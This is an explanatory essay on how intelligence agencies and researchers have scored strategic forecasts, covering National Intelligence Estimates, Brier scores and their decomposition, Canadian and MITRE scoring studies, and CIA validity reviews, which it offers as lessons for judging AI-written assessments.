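# Lessons from evaluating intelligence analysis for judging AI strategic assessments

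## What intelligence estimates are and how a forecast is scored

Intelligence agencies collect secrets and employ analysts to judge what those secrets and public information imply about what other countries can do and will do next. A strategic assessment is a written judgment about the intentions, capabilities or prospects of states and other actors, written to inform a decision. Much of what a reader wants from one is unknowable when the analyst writes it. As Sherman Kent wrote in *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994), "Estimating is what you do when you do not know." Kent, a historian from Yale, ran the CIA's estimates from 1952 to 1967, when the agencies were already trying to find out how often their estimates came true. AI systems can now write strategic assessments too, quickly and in any quantity, which makes the agencies' long and mixed experience of checking their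 own work useful to other people.

### National Intelligence Estimates

The most formal American strategic assessment is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a document whose text the intelligence agencies agree on. NIEs began in 1950, after the CIA's first analytical office failed to foresee North Korea's invasion of the South that June. President Truman chose General Walter Bedell Smith to overhaul the agency, and Smith replaced the office with one that produced NIEs. Agencies wrote about 1,500 estimates between 1950 and 1973, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, an archived guide from around 2008.

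A senior official, a congressional committee chair or a senior military officer asks for a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), and the Director of National Intelligence authorizes it. The National Intelligence Council (NIC), a group of senior regional and subject experts in the Director's office, then draws up terms of reference, which set out the questions, who drafts what, and a schedule. A lead drafter writes the text. Experts at the agencies comment on it, their representatives meet to debate it, and the CIA's clandestine service removes sources it considers unreliable. A board of senior agency representatives, chaired by the Director, approves the final version, which goes to the president, senior policymakers and the intelligence committees of Congress. According to The Fulcrum's account of the NIC, officers can settle a quick question in a few hours, while an NIE may take months.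 The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons took under three weeks, and the 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear program took seventeen months.

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) opens with its main conclusions, called key judgments. When the government declassifies part of an NIE, it usually releases only these. An agency that disagrees can record its dissent in a footnote. In 2002 the State Department's intelligence bureau used one to object that the evidence did not show Iraq rebuilding its nuclear weapons program, and its dissent proved far more accurate than the main text.

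John McLaughlin, who had been in charge of the estimates process, told the 9/11 Commission staff that this negotiation waters down judgments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011). A 2004 review by senior intelligence officials added that NIEs rarely contain new analysis, because the analysts who draft them usually also wrote the earlier papers they draw on. An NIE's score therefore reflects a committee's wording as much as anyone's foresight.

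The NIC is currently in poor shape. About 20 of its staff, including senior officers who oversaw analysis on Russia, China and Europe, had left or lost their posts by July 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Jay Clayton, who became Director in August, has since begun asking back some of the employees his predecessor's office dismissed, according to an NBC News story quoted in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026).

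### Why an assessment is hard to mark

Such a document is hard to score by waiting and then checking which sentences came true, as a single page on Taiwan shows. The page comes from the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The assessment is not an NIE, but the NIC prepared it with the other agencies, and it is public.

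Some sentences on the page state facts. China's military has at times increased the scope, size and pace of its operations around Taiwan, and a reader can check that today against counts of ships and flights. Other sentences are explanations that describe what people think, such as that Chinese leaders would rather achieve unification without force, and that Chinese officials recognize an amphibious invasion could easily fail. These explanations may well be true, but no event in the next year or two will show whether they are, because a government that refrains from invading might do so out of preference, out of fear, or because it has other things to deal with.

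ODNI (2026) forecast that in 2026 Beijing "probably will continue seeking to set the conditions for eventual unification" short of conflict. Nearly any year without a war would fit this forecast, since trade offers, military exercises and pressure on Taiwanese politicians can all count as setting conditions. It is also hard to imagine how the analysts could be wrong in their judgment that Beijing "almost certainly" will consider its army's readiness, Taiwan's politics and the chance of American intervention when it decides whether to use force.

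Some claims are conditional. One example is that if the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan, Chinese cyber attacks would probably cause "significant but recoverable" disruption to American transportation. This claim is fairly definite and would matter a great deal to a military planner, but nobody can check it unless the United States intervenes in such a war.

The sentence a scorer is most likely to misread is the judgment that China's leaders "do not currently plan" to invade Taiwan in 2027. It is a claim about their plans as of March 2026, not a forecast that they won't invade. If they later changed their minds and invaded, the judgment would still have been correct when ODNI published it. It would have been false if they had a plan at the time and later shelved it, though the lack of an invasion in 2027 would make it look correct.

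To be scored, a forecast must be resolvable, meaning its wording is tight enough that people who disagree about its merits would still agree on whether it came true. An invented example is "Chinese forces will land on and hold territory that Taiwan's government now administers before January 1, 2028: 3%." It has a deadline, an event that outsiders can observe and a probability. But it leaves out most of what the page was for, since a minister reading about Taiwan wants to know what Beijing is considering and what might change its mind. This trade-off between resolvability and usefulness always remains to some extent. Scoring covers only the resolvable part of an assessment, which is a small part of the Taiwan page.

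### Three yardsticks, and the trouble with influence

In *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, Kevin Riehle (2025), a former US counterintelligence analyst, compares three questions that agencies have asked about their finished reports: whether a report met standards of reasoning and sourcing, whether its judgments were accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision. He considers none of these tests foolproof. The standards form an official checklist, and the central office that grades reports against it normally leaves out accuracy, which it considers too hard to determine. Checks on accuracy go back to the early 1950s and ran into the problems of the Taiwan page.

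Influence is a weak measure of the quality of intelligence, even though intelligence is produced to be used and Riehle calls influence the ultimate question.

One difficulty is telling whether an estimate influenced policy. From 1955 the CIA compiled quarterly lists of the estimates that had been used in national security policy papers. On one list, an estimate from July 1958 appears as a contribution to a paper dated May 1958; Riehle supposes that the CIA had briefed officials from the draft. Even where the dates line up, an entry shows only that somebody used the estimate, not whether the policy would have been different without it. Riehle once wrote a report and, a few days later, saw an operation take place that was directly in line with it. The reader sent no feedback, so Riehle never learned whether the report had influenced the operation. Feedback forms help only a little, because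 few readers fill them in and those who do tend to be the most or least satisfied.

A deeper problem with grading estimates by their influence is that accurate estimates can have little influence and inaccurate ones can have a lot. In October 1990 an NIE forecast that Yugoslavia's federal system would be gone within a year and that the state would break up, with serious violence between its peoples. Croatia and Slovenia declared independence the following June. The estimate had little effect in Washington. Riehle, drawing on a study by Gregory Treverton and Renanah Miles, gives several reasons: officials were focused on the Soviet Union, two of the most senior already considered themselves experts on Yugoslavia, and the analysts had concluded that the United States could do little to hold the country together. When analysts correctly conclude that nothing can be done, their estimate gives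 policymakers nothing to act on, so grading by influence would penalize it for that correct conclusion.

The opposite case also dates from late 1990, when intelligence assessments held that a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait would last at least six months and cause many casualties. According to an account quoted by the Congressional Research Service, several senators, including the chairmen of the Intelligence and Armed Services committees, voted against authorizing the war largely because of these assessments. The ground war ended in days, with relatively few American casualties. Judged by influence alone, the assessments would count as a great success even though their forecasts were wrong.

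A more recent case is harder to judge. In February 2026 the NIC concluded that neither limited airstrikes nor a long campaign would be likely to bring a new government to power in Iran, even if the attackers killed the current leaders. *U.S. intel assessment* (Price and Jalonick, 2026) reports this, citing two people familiar with the classified document. The United States and Israel attacked on February 28. On March 8 Iran's clerics chose the dead supreme leader's son as his successor, which fitted the NIC's judgment, at least that early in the war. The forecast was conditional and its condition came true, so for once outsiders could begin to check it. *Iran, Trump, and the Misapplied Label of Intelligence Failure* (O'Neill, 2026) places the failure in the president's decision-making and not in the analysis, which seems fair to the analysts. But the defense secretary maintained that the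 war was not about regime change, and an official who shared that view could have believed the assessment and still thought it irrelevant. *Estimating the estimators* (Griffin) notes that the administration declined to say whether the president was briefed on it before the attack. Someone who grades assessments by their influence cannot tell whether a reader ignored a document, never saw it, or had a decent reason to set it aside.

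An analyst who wants influence above all can easily get it by writing what the reader already thinks. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that American analysts are learning to keep quiet from firings and revoked security clearances. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, fired the NIC's acting chair after the release of a memo that contradicted the administration's grounds for deporting Venezuelan immigrants. In an office like that, the most influential papers will tend to be the agreeable ones. Kent proposed a better aim, which was for analysts to be relevant and credible. A policymaker might still overrule them, but never because their work was inaccurate, incomplete or biased, and would feel "thoroughly uncomfortable" doing so.

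### Scoring a forecast

Measuring accuracy requires numbers, but analysts mostly use verbal probabilities such as "likely" or "almost certain". One reader may take "probably" to mean 55% and another 80%. ODNI used "may" to describe the effect of a Taiwan war on American access to semiconductors, and that word is compatible with almost any figure.

Once a forecast has a number and a clear outcome, the usual way to score it is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, a meteorologist who proposed it in 1950. Take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, square the result, and average over all the forecasts:

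$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability for event $i$, $o_i$ is the outcome (1 or 0) and $N$ is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% on an event that happens scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$. The same forecast on an event that does not happen scores $0.8^2 = 0.64$, sixteen times as much. Always saying 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a score of 0.25 requires no knowledge. The score for a forecast of "probably" depends on how the marker reads the word. If the event does not happen, reading it as 55% gives a score of 0.30, and reading it as 80% gives 0.64.

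Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 80% likely and says so expects a score of $0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.64 = 0.16$. Exaggerating to 100% or retreating to 60% worsens the expected score to 0.20. In general, a person who believes $p$ and states $q$ expects $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$, and the second term is zero only when $q = p$.

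Some forecasting tournaments use a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2. It adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, including "it does not happen", so scores on yes-or-no questions double. An 80% forecast scores 0.08 if the event happens and 1.28 if it doesn't, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.5. A score of 0.3 is therefore worse than always forecasting 50% on the 0-to-1 scale but better on the 0-to-2 scale, so interpreting a published score requires knowing which scale it uses.

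A Brier score means little on its own because it depends heavily on how often the events happen. In an imaginary example, four forecasters predict whether each of 100 countries will have a coup attempt within a year. Ten countries do, so the base rate, the frequency of events of this kind, is 10%. The four forecasters treat this base rate very differently.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
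|---|---|---|
| Shrugger | 50% for every country | 0.25 |
| Base-rate user | 10% for every country | 0.09 |
| Specialist | 40% for 20 countries, where 8 attempts occur; 2.5% for the other 80, where 2 occur | 0.0675 |
| Overconfident specialist | 80% for the same 20 countries; 2.5% for the other 80 | 0.0995 |

The base-rate user is perfectly calibrated, meaning the stated probabilities match the rate at which such events happen. But the forecasts contain no information about any particular country, so they lack discrimination, which is how well a forecaster separates the events that happen from those that do not. The specialist has both calibration and discrimination. The overconfident specialist picks out the same 20 dangerous countries but says 80% where the true rate is 40%, and so scores worse than the base-rate user.

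The score splits exactly into these parts. The base rate alone contributes $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. Discrimination lowers the score by the squared gap between each group's rate of coup attempts and the overall 10%, weighted by the group's share of countries and added up across groups. That comes to $0.2 \times 0.3^2 + 0.8 \times 0.075^2 = 0.0225$, which leaves the specialist's 0.0675. Poor calibration raises the score. For the overconfident specialist it adds $0.2 \times 0.4^2 = 0.032$, which brings the total to 0.0995. The split is useful because a reader can correct for poor calibration but not for a lack of discrimination. A reader who knows the overconfident specialist's record can treat each 80% as 40% and recover a good forecast. No such correction will help with the base-rate user, whose forecast is the same for every country.

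The coup example also shows why counting right and wrong calls overstates the skill of people who forecast rare events. Someone who predicts "no coup attempt" for every country is right 90% of the time. Wars, coups and invasions are mostly rare in any given year, so a high hit rate on such questions may reflect only the base rate.

Readers of intelligence analysis have to decide how far to trust it, and governments and AI laboratories now have to do the same with strategic assessments written by AI systems. Such an assessment might be twenty fluent pages on what Beijing will do about Taiwan, with sources, alternative explanations and perhaps a probability on every forecast. The reader has to make a decision this month, but most of the events forecast are a year or more away.

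## Scoring forecasts extracted from written intelligence reports

A reader in that position would like to know how the same author's earlier forecasts turned out. Intelligence agencies seldom keep a record of this, but since the late 2000s a few researchers have extracted forecasts from old intelligence reports and scored them against what happened.

### From a report to a score

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) is the fullest attempt at this scoring. It covers reports that 15 Middle East and Africa analysts at a Canadian office wrote for the government between March 2005 and December 2011. The researchers started with 3,881 judgments. About a quarter explained something past or already under way and another 15% were conditional, which left 2,315 unconditional forecasts. Of these, 372 used words such as "could" or "might", which were too vague to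 convert to a numerical probability. The outcome was clear for 1,562 of the other 1,943. The researchers then dropped 48 that teams had written or that lacked some data, leaving 1,514, or 39% of the original judgments.

In the United States, *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) scored ten public documents. Eight came from the private publishers Stratfor and Jane's, and two were the declassified key judgments of NIEs on Iraq and on terrorism. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) extended the set to fourteen. Most of this work took place at the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that does research for the US government.

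Mistakes can occur at every step. Whoever extracts the forecasts may skip dull ones, or count a forecast twice if it appears in both the key judgments and the body. Mandel and Barnes counted only the first appearance. Compound sentences are also hard to score. In the Iraq estimate of January 2007, the agencies judged that outside actors were not likely to be a major driver of violence or of the prospects for stability. The MITRE team split this sentence in two, and its raters marked the half about violence wrong and the half about stability right. The estimate also gave no clear deadline, so the team set one of July 2009, and a different date could have changed some of the verdicts.

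Leaving out forecasts with unclear outcomes makes an office look more accurate than it is if its vaguest forecasts were also its worst. To check for this, Mandel and Barnes put those forecasts back in, coding their outcomes as 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 depending on which way the evidence leaned. The average Brier score worsened from 0.074 to 0.090, which is still good. This test is fairly lenient, since a forecast of 100% is penalized only 0.25 when the outcome is coded as 0.5.

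Someone other than the author then has to decide what happened. In Canada, two outside experts did this and agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts they both coded. The MITRE team hid more from its raters, who saw only a list of events in the past tense and did not know whether the document had forecast that each event would or would not happen. When two raters both gave a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time.

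Coding errors do more than add noise, because they make good forecasters look overconfident. Suppose that 75% of a set of events really happened, just as the forecaster said, and that raters get one verdict in ten wrong. The share they mark as having happened will be about

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

To correct for raters' mistakes, Lehner and colleagues estimated from the 79% agreement that each rater was right about 88% of the time. Among events that readers took to be 90% likely, the correction raised the estimated share that happened from 80% to 84%. It assumes that raters make mistakes independently, which is doubtful if they all check the same newspapers.

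### Turning words into numbers

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion would succeed at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean good odds. Friedman, Baker and colleagues retell the story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018). Anyone who scores an old report faces the same problem throughout, because they have to work out what probability the writer meant by phrases like this.

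The simplest way to score forecasts expressed in words is to convert the words to numbers using a fixed table. Alan Barnes, who directed the Canadian division, had given his analysts a table in which "very unlikely" meant 10% and "almost certain" meant 90%. His co-author David Mandel explained in the magazine Policy Options that the analysts recorded these figures internally, but the reports sent to readers contained only the words. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, suggest something similar for the seven-step scale of probability words at the front of recent NIEs. If the steps are equal, each covers about 14 percentage points, and a scorer can use the midpoint, which makes "likely" 65%.

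A table takes little effort to use, and every scorer who uses it gets the same answer. But the figures are partly arbitrary. "Very unlikely" is 21% on the American scale, twice the Canadian figure. A table also works only if authors use its words. US agencies defined fourteen probability terms at the back of their 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the presidential election. Friedman and colleagues note that the agencies used none of these terms in the key judgments and gave levels of confidence instead.

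The MITRE team developed an alternative in which several people read the whole document and write down the probability they think it conveys for each event, leaving aside their own beliefs. The scorer averages their answers. For the sentence about outside actors and violence in Iraq, five readers gave 80%, 85%, 75%, 85% and 70%. Wide disagreement suggests that a sentence conveyed very little about what would happen. For example, the Iraq estimate described Turkey as determined to eliminate a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq. Three readers put the implied chance that Turkey would do it at 70%, 50% and 30%, and the raters could not agree afterwards on whether Turkey had done so.

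Experts could determine the outcomes of 144 events forecast in the ten original documents, and the readers' probabilities matched those outcomes fairly well. Of the 34 events that readers rated 80% likely, 28 happened, as did 7 of the 15 rated 60% likely. The probabilities typically differed from the observed frequencies by about ten percentage points and were slightly overconfident.

Discrimination was much worse. Across the fourteen documents, events that happened had an average inferred probability of 74%, and events that did not happen had 52%. For the Iraq estimate the averages were 62% and 58%, so its key judgments barely distinguished between the two groups, though this comparison used only 26 events. Lehner and colleagues attribute the poor discrimination to how people write such documents. Writers leave out the obvious and concentrate on events they think are likely, so most of their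 forecasts fall between 70% and 90%. Forecasts in such a narrow range cannot discriminate much, however good the forecaster is. This seems a sound defence of the analysts, but it is less help to policymakers, who have only the forecasts that the documents include.

Readers may also confuse what a document implies with what they think. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, used a version of the method on 41 classified reports. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is...*, calculated that the probabilities readers inferred from the reports correlated at 0.52 with their own forecasts, which they had written down just before. Some correlation is natural, since a sensible reader and a sensible report will often agree, but a report's low score under this method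 could be partly due to the reader's error.

The table analysts had as they wrote shows what they meant by a probability word, and readers' estimates show what readers took it to mean. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed roughly a decade of the Canadian work and found that forecasts become substantially less accurate if readers go by their own understanding of the words. The table is fairer to the analyst, but a government that wants to know how much its ministers can learn from a report as printed should use readers' estimates.

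### Why analysts object

Many analysts think that scoring forecasts extracted from written reports is impossible or a bad idea. Lehner and colleagues paraphrase the arguments they kept hearing against it, and Friedman and Zeckhauser answer a similar list.

A single hedged forecast can never be right or wrong, as some analysts complain, but many forecasts together can reveal poor judgment. Friedman and Zeckhauser compare this to poker, where a poor judge of odds will win some hands but the poor judgment shows over many. Other analysts object that every intelligence question is unique, so averaging over them is meaningless. The reply is that scoring measures the analysts rather than the events. If the same question came up often, past frequencies would answer it and nobody would need an analyst.

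Analysts who think measurement is undesirable told the MITRE team that forecasting is "a fool's errand", or that the real product is understanding and options. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that accuracy is only one part of quality. Useful warnings come early, while the danger is still improbable. Despite worries to the contrary, scoring would not punish the analysts who give them, provided they state the probability honestly. An analyst who gives ten dangers a 10% chance each is well calibrated if nine of them never materialize.

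The strongest objection to scoring forecasts is that good analysis can lead to a wrong forecast and bad analysis to a right one, so reviewers should examine the reasoning. Lehner and colleagues agree that this is the way to study any one failure, but they object to relying on it alone because experts in many fields have drawn confident and mistaken lessons from reviewing their own work. Experienced police investigators, for example, believe they can tell when a suspect is lying, but in experiments they do no better than untrained students. Faulty memory makes this worse. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political experts misremembered their own forecasts by 10 to 15 percentage points, in the direction of what had happened. An analyst who wrote that something "may occur" can even more easily remember the forecast as correct.

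Based on this research, Lehner and colleagues predicted that intelligence forecasts would prove much less accurate than analysts believed. They reported that their ten documents did not support this prediction. The analysts' confidence may have been better founded than the psychologists expected, and nobody could have learned this without scoring the forecasts.

Scoring forecasts also takes staff time. Abbot Smith, a CIA official, guessed in 1969 that scoring nearly twenty years of estimates would mean going through at least 25,000 judgments. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that four people who each evaluated one judgment a day would keep up. Those four would have to work weekends, but six people could do it in a normal work week, and one judgment a day is not a demanding pace. As a better option, Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that analysts could enter their main forecasts in a database on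 the day they submit a report, with a probability and a date for checking the outcome, and leave the published text unchanged. The database would also show whether an agency had considered an event before it happened, and whether the long review process makes estimates more accurate or only delays them.

All this makes a convincing case that agencies can score forecasts. It is less clear how much of an American estimate they could score, and Friedman and Zeckhauser, who had no access to a representative sample, do not guess. In Canada, where the head of the division had set out to make forecasts checkable, 39% of the judgments could be scored. Even there, analysts disliked giving numbers. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, reports Barnes's finding that analysts thought numbers were hard to calculate for the events they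 were forecasting and worried that they would mislead readers.

### How accurate the Canadian analysts were

They were very accurate. In 94% of the 1,514 forecasts, the analyst had put the probability on the correct side of 50%. The average Brier score was 0.074, and it splits up in the same way as the scores in the coup example:

$$0.240 - 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074$$

Forecasting the base rate every time would have scored 0.240. Discrimination lowered that by 0.182, or about 76%, and imperfect calibration raised it by 0.016. For the best political experts in Tetlock's long study, the reduction from discrimination was about 20%. Mandel is rightly wary of this comparison. Tetlock's experts answered set questions anonymously, while the Canadian analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers, who reviewed them, often after consulting other specialists. The score therefore reflects the office's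 work as much as any individual's.

Discrimination can also be expressed as how often analysts gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not, when one of each is picked at random. They did so about 94% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was 95% for senior analysts and 91% for junior analysts. It was 97% for forecasts that experts rated as easier and 91% for harder ones. Forecasts looking less than six months ahead did not clearly differ from those looking further ahead.

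The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than their probabilities implied, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were most underconfident on harder forecasts and on those that mattered most to policymakers. By contrast, most studies of judgment find that people are overconfident on hard questions. Mandel and Barnes attribute the difference to accountability, arguing that analysts who expect tough questioning over an important mistake move their forecasts toward 50%. Even so, few forecasts fell between 40% and 60%.

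Mandel, Barnes and Richards (2014), in *A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts*, found the same combination of high accuracy and underconfidence in 1,422 forecasts, some of them from interdepartmental committee reports. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found it again after translating the verbal probabilities in 2,013 forecasts into numbers. They had examined 3,622 forecasts, but the wording of the other 1,609, or 44%, was too imprecise to translate.

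### Whether the questions were easy

The analysts may have scored well by forecasting things that anyone could have foreseen. One published example is a judgment that neither of two countries was at all likely to start a war within six months (10%). Another is that distrust between a country and an armed group was almost certain to stop them from forming a stronger alliance (90%). Both predict no change. But no change counts as a "no" in the first forecast and a "yes" in the second, so the two offset each other in the base rate. A set of such forecasts can therefore look evenly balanced, and hard, even though a person who always predicted no change would do well on it. Lehner and colleagues also noticed that 159 of 560 forecasts in an early Canadian batch had a probability of 100%, against 4 of 147 in the documents they scored themselves.

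Mandel and Barnes tested whether easy questions explained the good results. In the first study, discrimination was still very good on the forecasts that experts rated as harder, although this rating is imperfect because a forecast that went wrong may look harder in hindsight. In the 2017 study, key judgments were just as accurate as forecasts in general. They also separated out forecasts at or below 5% and at or above 95%, reasoning that analysts are most certain when the question is easy. If easy questions had produced the good results, these forecasts should have done best, but their discrimination was worse than that of the other forecasts and their calibration was no different.

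They then assigned a probability of 50% to each of the 1,609 forecasts they could not code, as if the analyst had known nothing. The full set still did far better than several guessing strategies.

Together these checks make it unlikely that easy questions fully explain the results. It is harder to tell how skilled the analysts were, because key judgments are important but not necessarily difficult, and beating guesswork is easier than beating an attentive newspaper reader. Measuring what the office added would have required someone else to forecast the same questions at the same time.

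### Correcting forecasts after the fact

If an office is consistently too timid, someone can correct its forecasts before they reach the reader. Mandel and Barnes did this with a formula that pushes each probability $f$ away from 50%:

$$t = \frac{f^a}{f^a + (1-f)^a}$$

With $a = 1$ nothing changes, and larger values move forecasts further from 50%. Calibration was best at $a = 2.2$, which turns 75% into about 92% and 25% into about 8%. This reduced the typical gap between forecast and reality from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. Mandel and Barnes also tried a cruder version that an office could apply by hand. It moves each forecast to another point on the scale the analysts already used, so 60% becomes 75% and 75% becomes 90%. With this version, the typical gap was 4.6 points.

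The researchers chose the value 2.2 using the same forecasts they then used to measure the improvement, so new forecasts would probably improve less. If another office were overconfident, the same correction would make its forecasts worse. Regular readers might also have learned to read "likely" from this office as "very likely", so they would adjust the corrected forecast a second time.

Another drawback of the by-hand version is that it turns 90% into 100%. This improves the Brier score if more than 95% of such events happen. But a minister who hears that something is certain may not plan for the alternative, and the score doesn't measure that.

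### What rounding costs

Some officials argue that this arithmetic is misplaced because world politics is too complicated for anyone to tell a 60% chance from a 70% one. If they are right, replacing numerical probabilities with a few verbal categories loses nothing. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 numerical forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made on 380 questions between 2011 and 2015, in a forecasting tournament that the US government sponsored. The researchers sorted the probabilities into a few broad categories, replaced each with the midpoint of its category, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. They looked separately at "superforecasters", the top 2% of performers in each year.

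| Forecasts rounded to | Average worsening, all forecasters | Average worsening, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The seven official verbal categories of 2015 | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal categories | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three categories, like levels of confidence | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two categories, like "we judge" and its opposite | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' average losses look absurdly large because they include large percentage increases in very small scores. A person who says 1% about an event that does not happen scores 0.0001. With seven equal categories, the forecast becomes 7%, and the score rises about fiftyfold but remains tiny. The superforecasters' median losses are much smaller, from 1.7% with the official categories to 142% with only two.

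Most forecasters lose very little accuracy by using the official seven-word scale, as long as readers interpret each word exactly as the scale defines it. They lose much more when agencies write only "we judge" or "with high confidence". Mandel and Irwin's result suggests that readers who supply their own meanings also cause much of the loss. They recommend printing the numbers, which would address both problems.

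Once the researchers allowed for overall skill, neither education nor numeracy predicted which forecasters could make finer distinctions in probability. Forecasters randomly assigned to about an hour of probability training were better at making them, as were those randomly assigned to work in teams. The average superforecaster could make useful distinctions among about eleven levels of probability. However, the forecasts concerned events only 76 days away on average. Strategic assessments often concern events a year or more away, where such fine distinctions may not be useful.

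## Official reviews of how past estimates turned out

The questions in that tournament closed within weeks or months. The best evidence on longer-range forecasts comes from the agencies themselves, which began reviewing their old estimates in the early 1950s, including some that looked ten years ahead. These reviews seldom contain scores, and the reviewers had often helped write the estimates. But they had access to the secret files, and they asked why a forecast had failed, which a Brier score cannot show.

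### Britain's review of 1951

In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which produces the government's main assessments, ordered a review of its studies of communist intentions since January 1947. Riehle reports that the reviewers classed 25 of 36 assessments as "proved correct", 8 as "not yet proved incorrect" and 3 as incorrect. All three errors concerned China. The reviewers blamed a shortage of intercepted communications from the region and admitted that they did not yet understand how China's communist leaders thought.

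The committee's success rate was therefore somewhere between 69%, if all eight open cases went wrong, and 92%, if they all came right. Those eight could equally have been described as "not yet proved correct", which would have sounded less favorable. Waiting longer would not have settled every case. In March 1950 the committee asked when the Soviet Union would feel ready to risk a major war. Its analysts answered that war was unlikely before 1952, but that Soviet leaders might attack if they thought their forces strong enough or believed the West was about to strike, a caveat that could have applied at any time in the Cold War.

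The reviewers admitted that the committee had sometimes worded its judgments equivocally and so allowed itself "a fairly wide margin of error". They also acknowledged that it had completely missed the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 and North Korea's attack on the South in 1950. Neither is among the three errors, because the reviewers counted only written assessments and the committee had not written one about either event.

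### The American validity studies

In the United States, the estimates office was already writing "post-mortems", which listed the information gaps that an estimate had exposed but did not cover whether its conclusions came true. In April 1955, the committee of agency heads that reviewed estimates agreed to add "validity studies", which would compare each estimate with events, usually after six months to a year. By 1962, the agencies had completed about 150 of these studies, covering more than 200 estimates.

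The agencies and officials who produced an estimate also reviewed it. When an estimate came up for revision, the agencies that had contributed to it sent in critiques of the old version. The Board of National Estimates, the senior panel that had overseen the original, combined these critiques and cleared the result with the agencies' representatives. The reviews used roughly three verdicts for the judgments: valid, flawed, or impossible to tell. Most reviews had a one- or two-page summary with no count of right and wrong judgments, and historians have found no common rule for deciding between the verdicts.

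Without a rule for judging estimates, reviewers could be oddly lenient or harsh. One group found that a 1956 estimate had missed specific developments in Soviet science, but ruled that intelligence analysts do not expect to predict such things and that the main conclusions stood. Another group reviewed an estimate that gave a "somewhat better than even chance" of a settlement in Algeria within a year. No settlement came, and the group called the estimate incorrect on its most important point. If the phrase is read as 55%, however, the forecast was so close to even odds that it scores only slightly worse than a coin toss.

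The Algerian study gave a more useful account of what caused the errors, one that an analyst could use in preparing the next Algerian estimate. It found that the estimators had overrated France's willingness to face the situation, missed the French government's turn to the right, and failed to foresee the Suez intervention or the nationalist mood that followed it in France.

The most searching of the studies dates from 1958, when Abbot Smith, Kent's deputy, reread more than 80 estimates on the Soviet Union from late 1950 through 1957. He found hundreds of judgments, most of them sound, and three errors that he considered truly serious:

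- The estimators had not foreseen how Soviet policy, especially foreign policy, would change after Stalin's death, and for a long time they did not adequately recognize that it had changed.
- They had not foreseen the upheavals in Eastern Europe in late 1956, or even hinted that such a thing was possible.
- They had not foreseen the Soviet Union's intervention in the Middle East in late 1955.

Smith was struck that the most important errors were all political and all came from resistance to the idea that the Soviet bloc would change. This fits well with the many sound judgments, because someone who always expects continuity, like a forecaster who predicts no coup anywhere, will usually be right but will miss the few changes for which a warning would have been most useful. Smith nonetheless saw no persistent tendency in the estimates that anyone could correct, which is a strange conclusion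 given his own evidence.

The program seems to have ended in 1962. Kent later wrote that his office was dismayed that it had not done a more convincing job, and was much relieved when the studies petered out.

### Smith's argument against a full tally

In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969), Smith explained to his colleagues why he no longer believed that anyone could calculate a "batting average" for the estimates, as he had once tried to do. Many of the 25,000 or more judgments were in subordinate clauses that nobody had ever disputed. Even if 95% were right, he thought that would be no cause for pride, because most were too easy. The average would mean no more than a major league team's average against a sandlot team.

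Counting only the important judgments would address this problem, but the tally would no longer be objective, because people disagree about which judgments are important. Importance can also be hard to see in advance. Smith pointed out that a 1958 estimate might well have begun a sentence with "Since no change is to be expected in the Sino-Soviet relationship". Probably no one would have questioned that assumption at the time, but within a few years it would have ranked among the worst errors on record.

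He also argued that nobody could check many of the judgments, for much the same reasons as with the Taiwan page. Other judgments turn out partly right. If the agencies forecast 500 missiles and the Soviets build 510, nobody would call that an error, but there is no obvious number at which the forecast becomes wrong.

Later work has answered some of Smith's criticisms. The Canadian researchers scored a large body of forecasts and found 94% accuracy, close to the 95% he had imagined. His complaint about easy questions still partly holds, because the researchers ran into problems when they tried to rule it out. His complaint about checking also partly holds. Riehle cites a 2016 evaluation by the central office that grades American intelligence reports, which unusually included accuracy. It rated 87% of the agencies' forecasts as accurate, and about 56% of those from the Office of Naval Intelligence,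 but classed 45% of all judgments as unclear.

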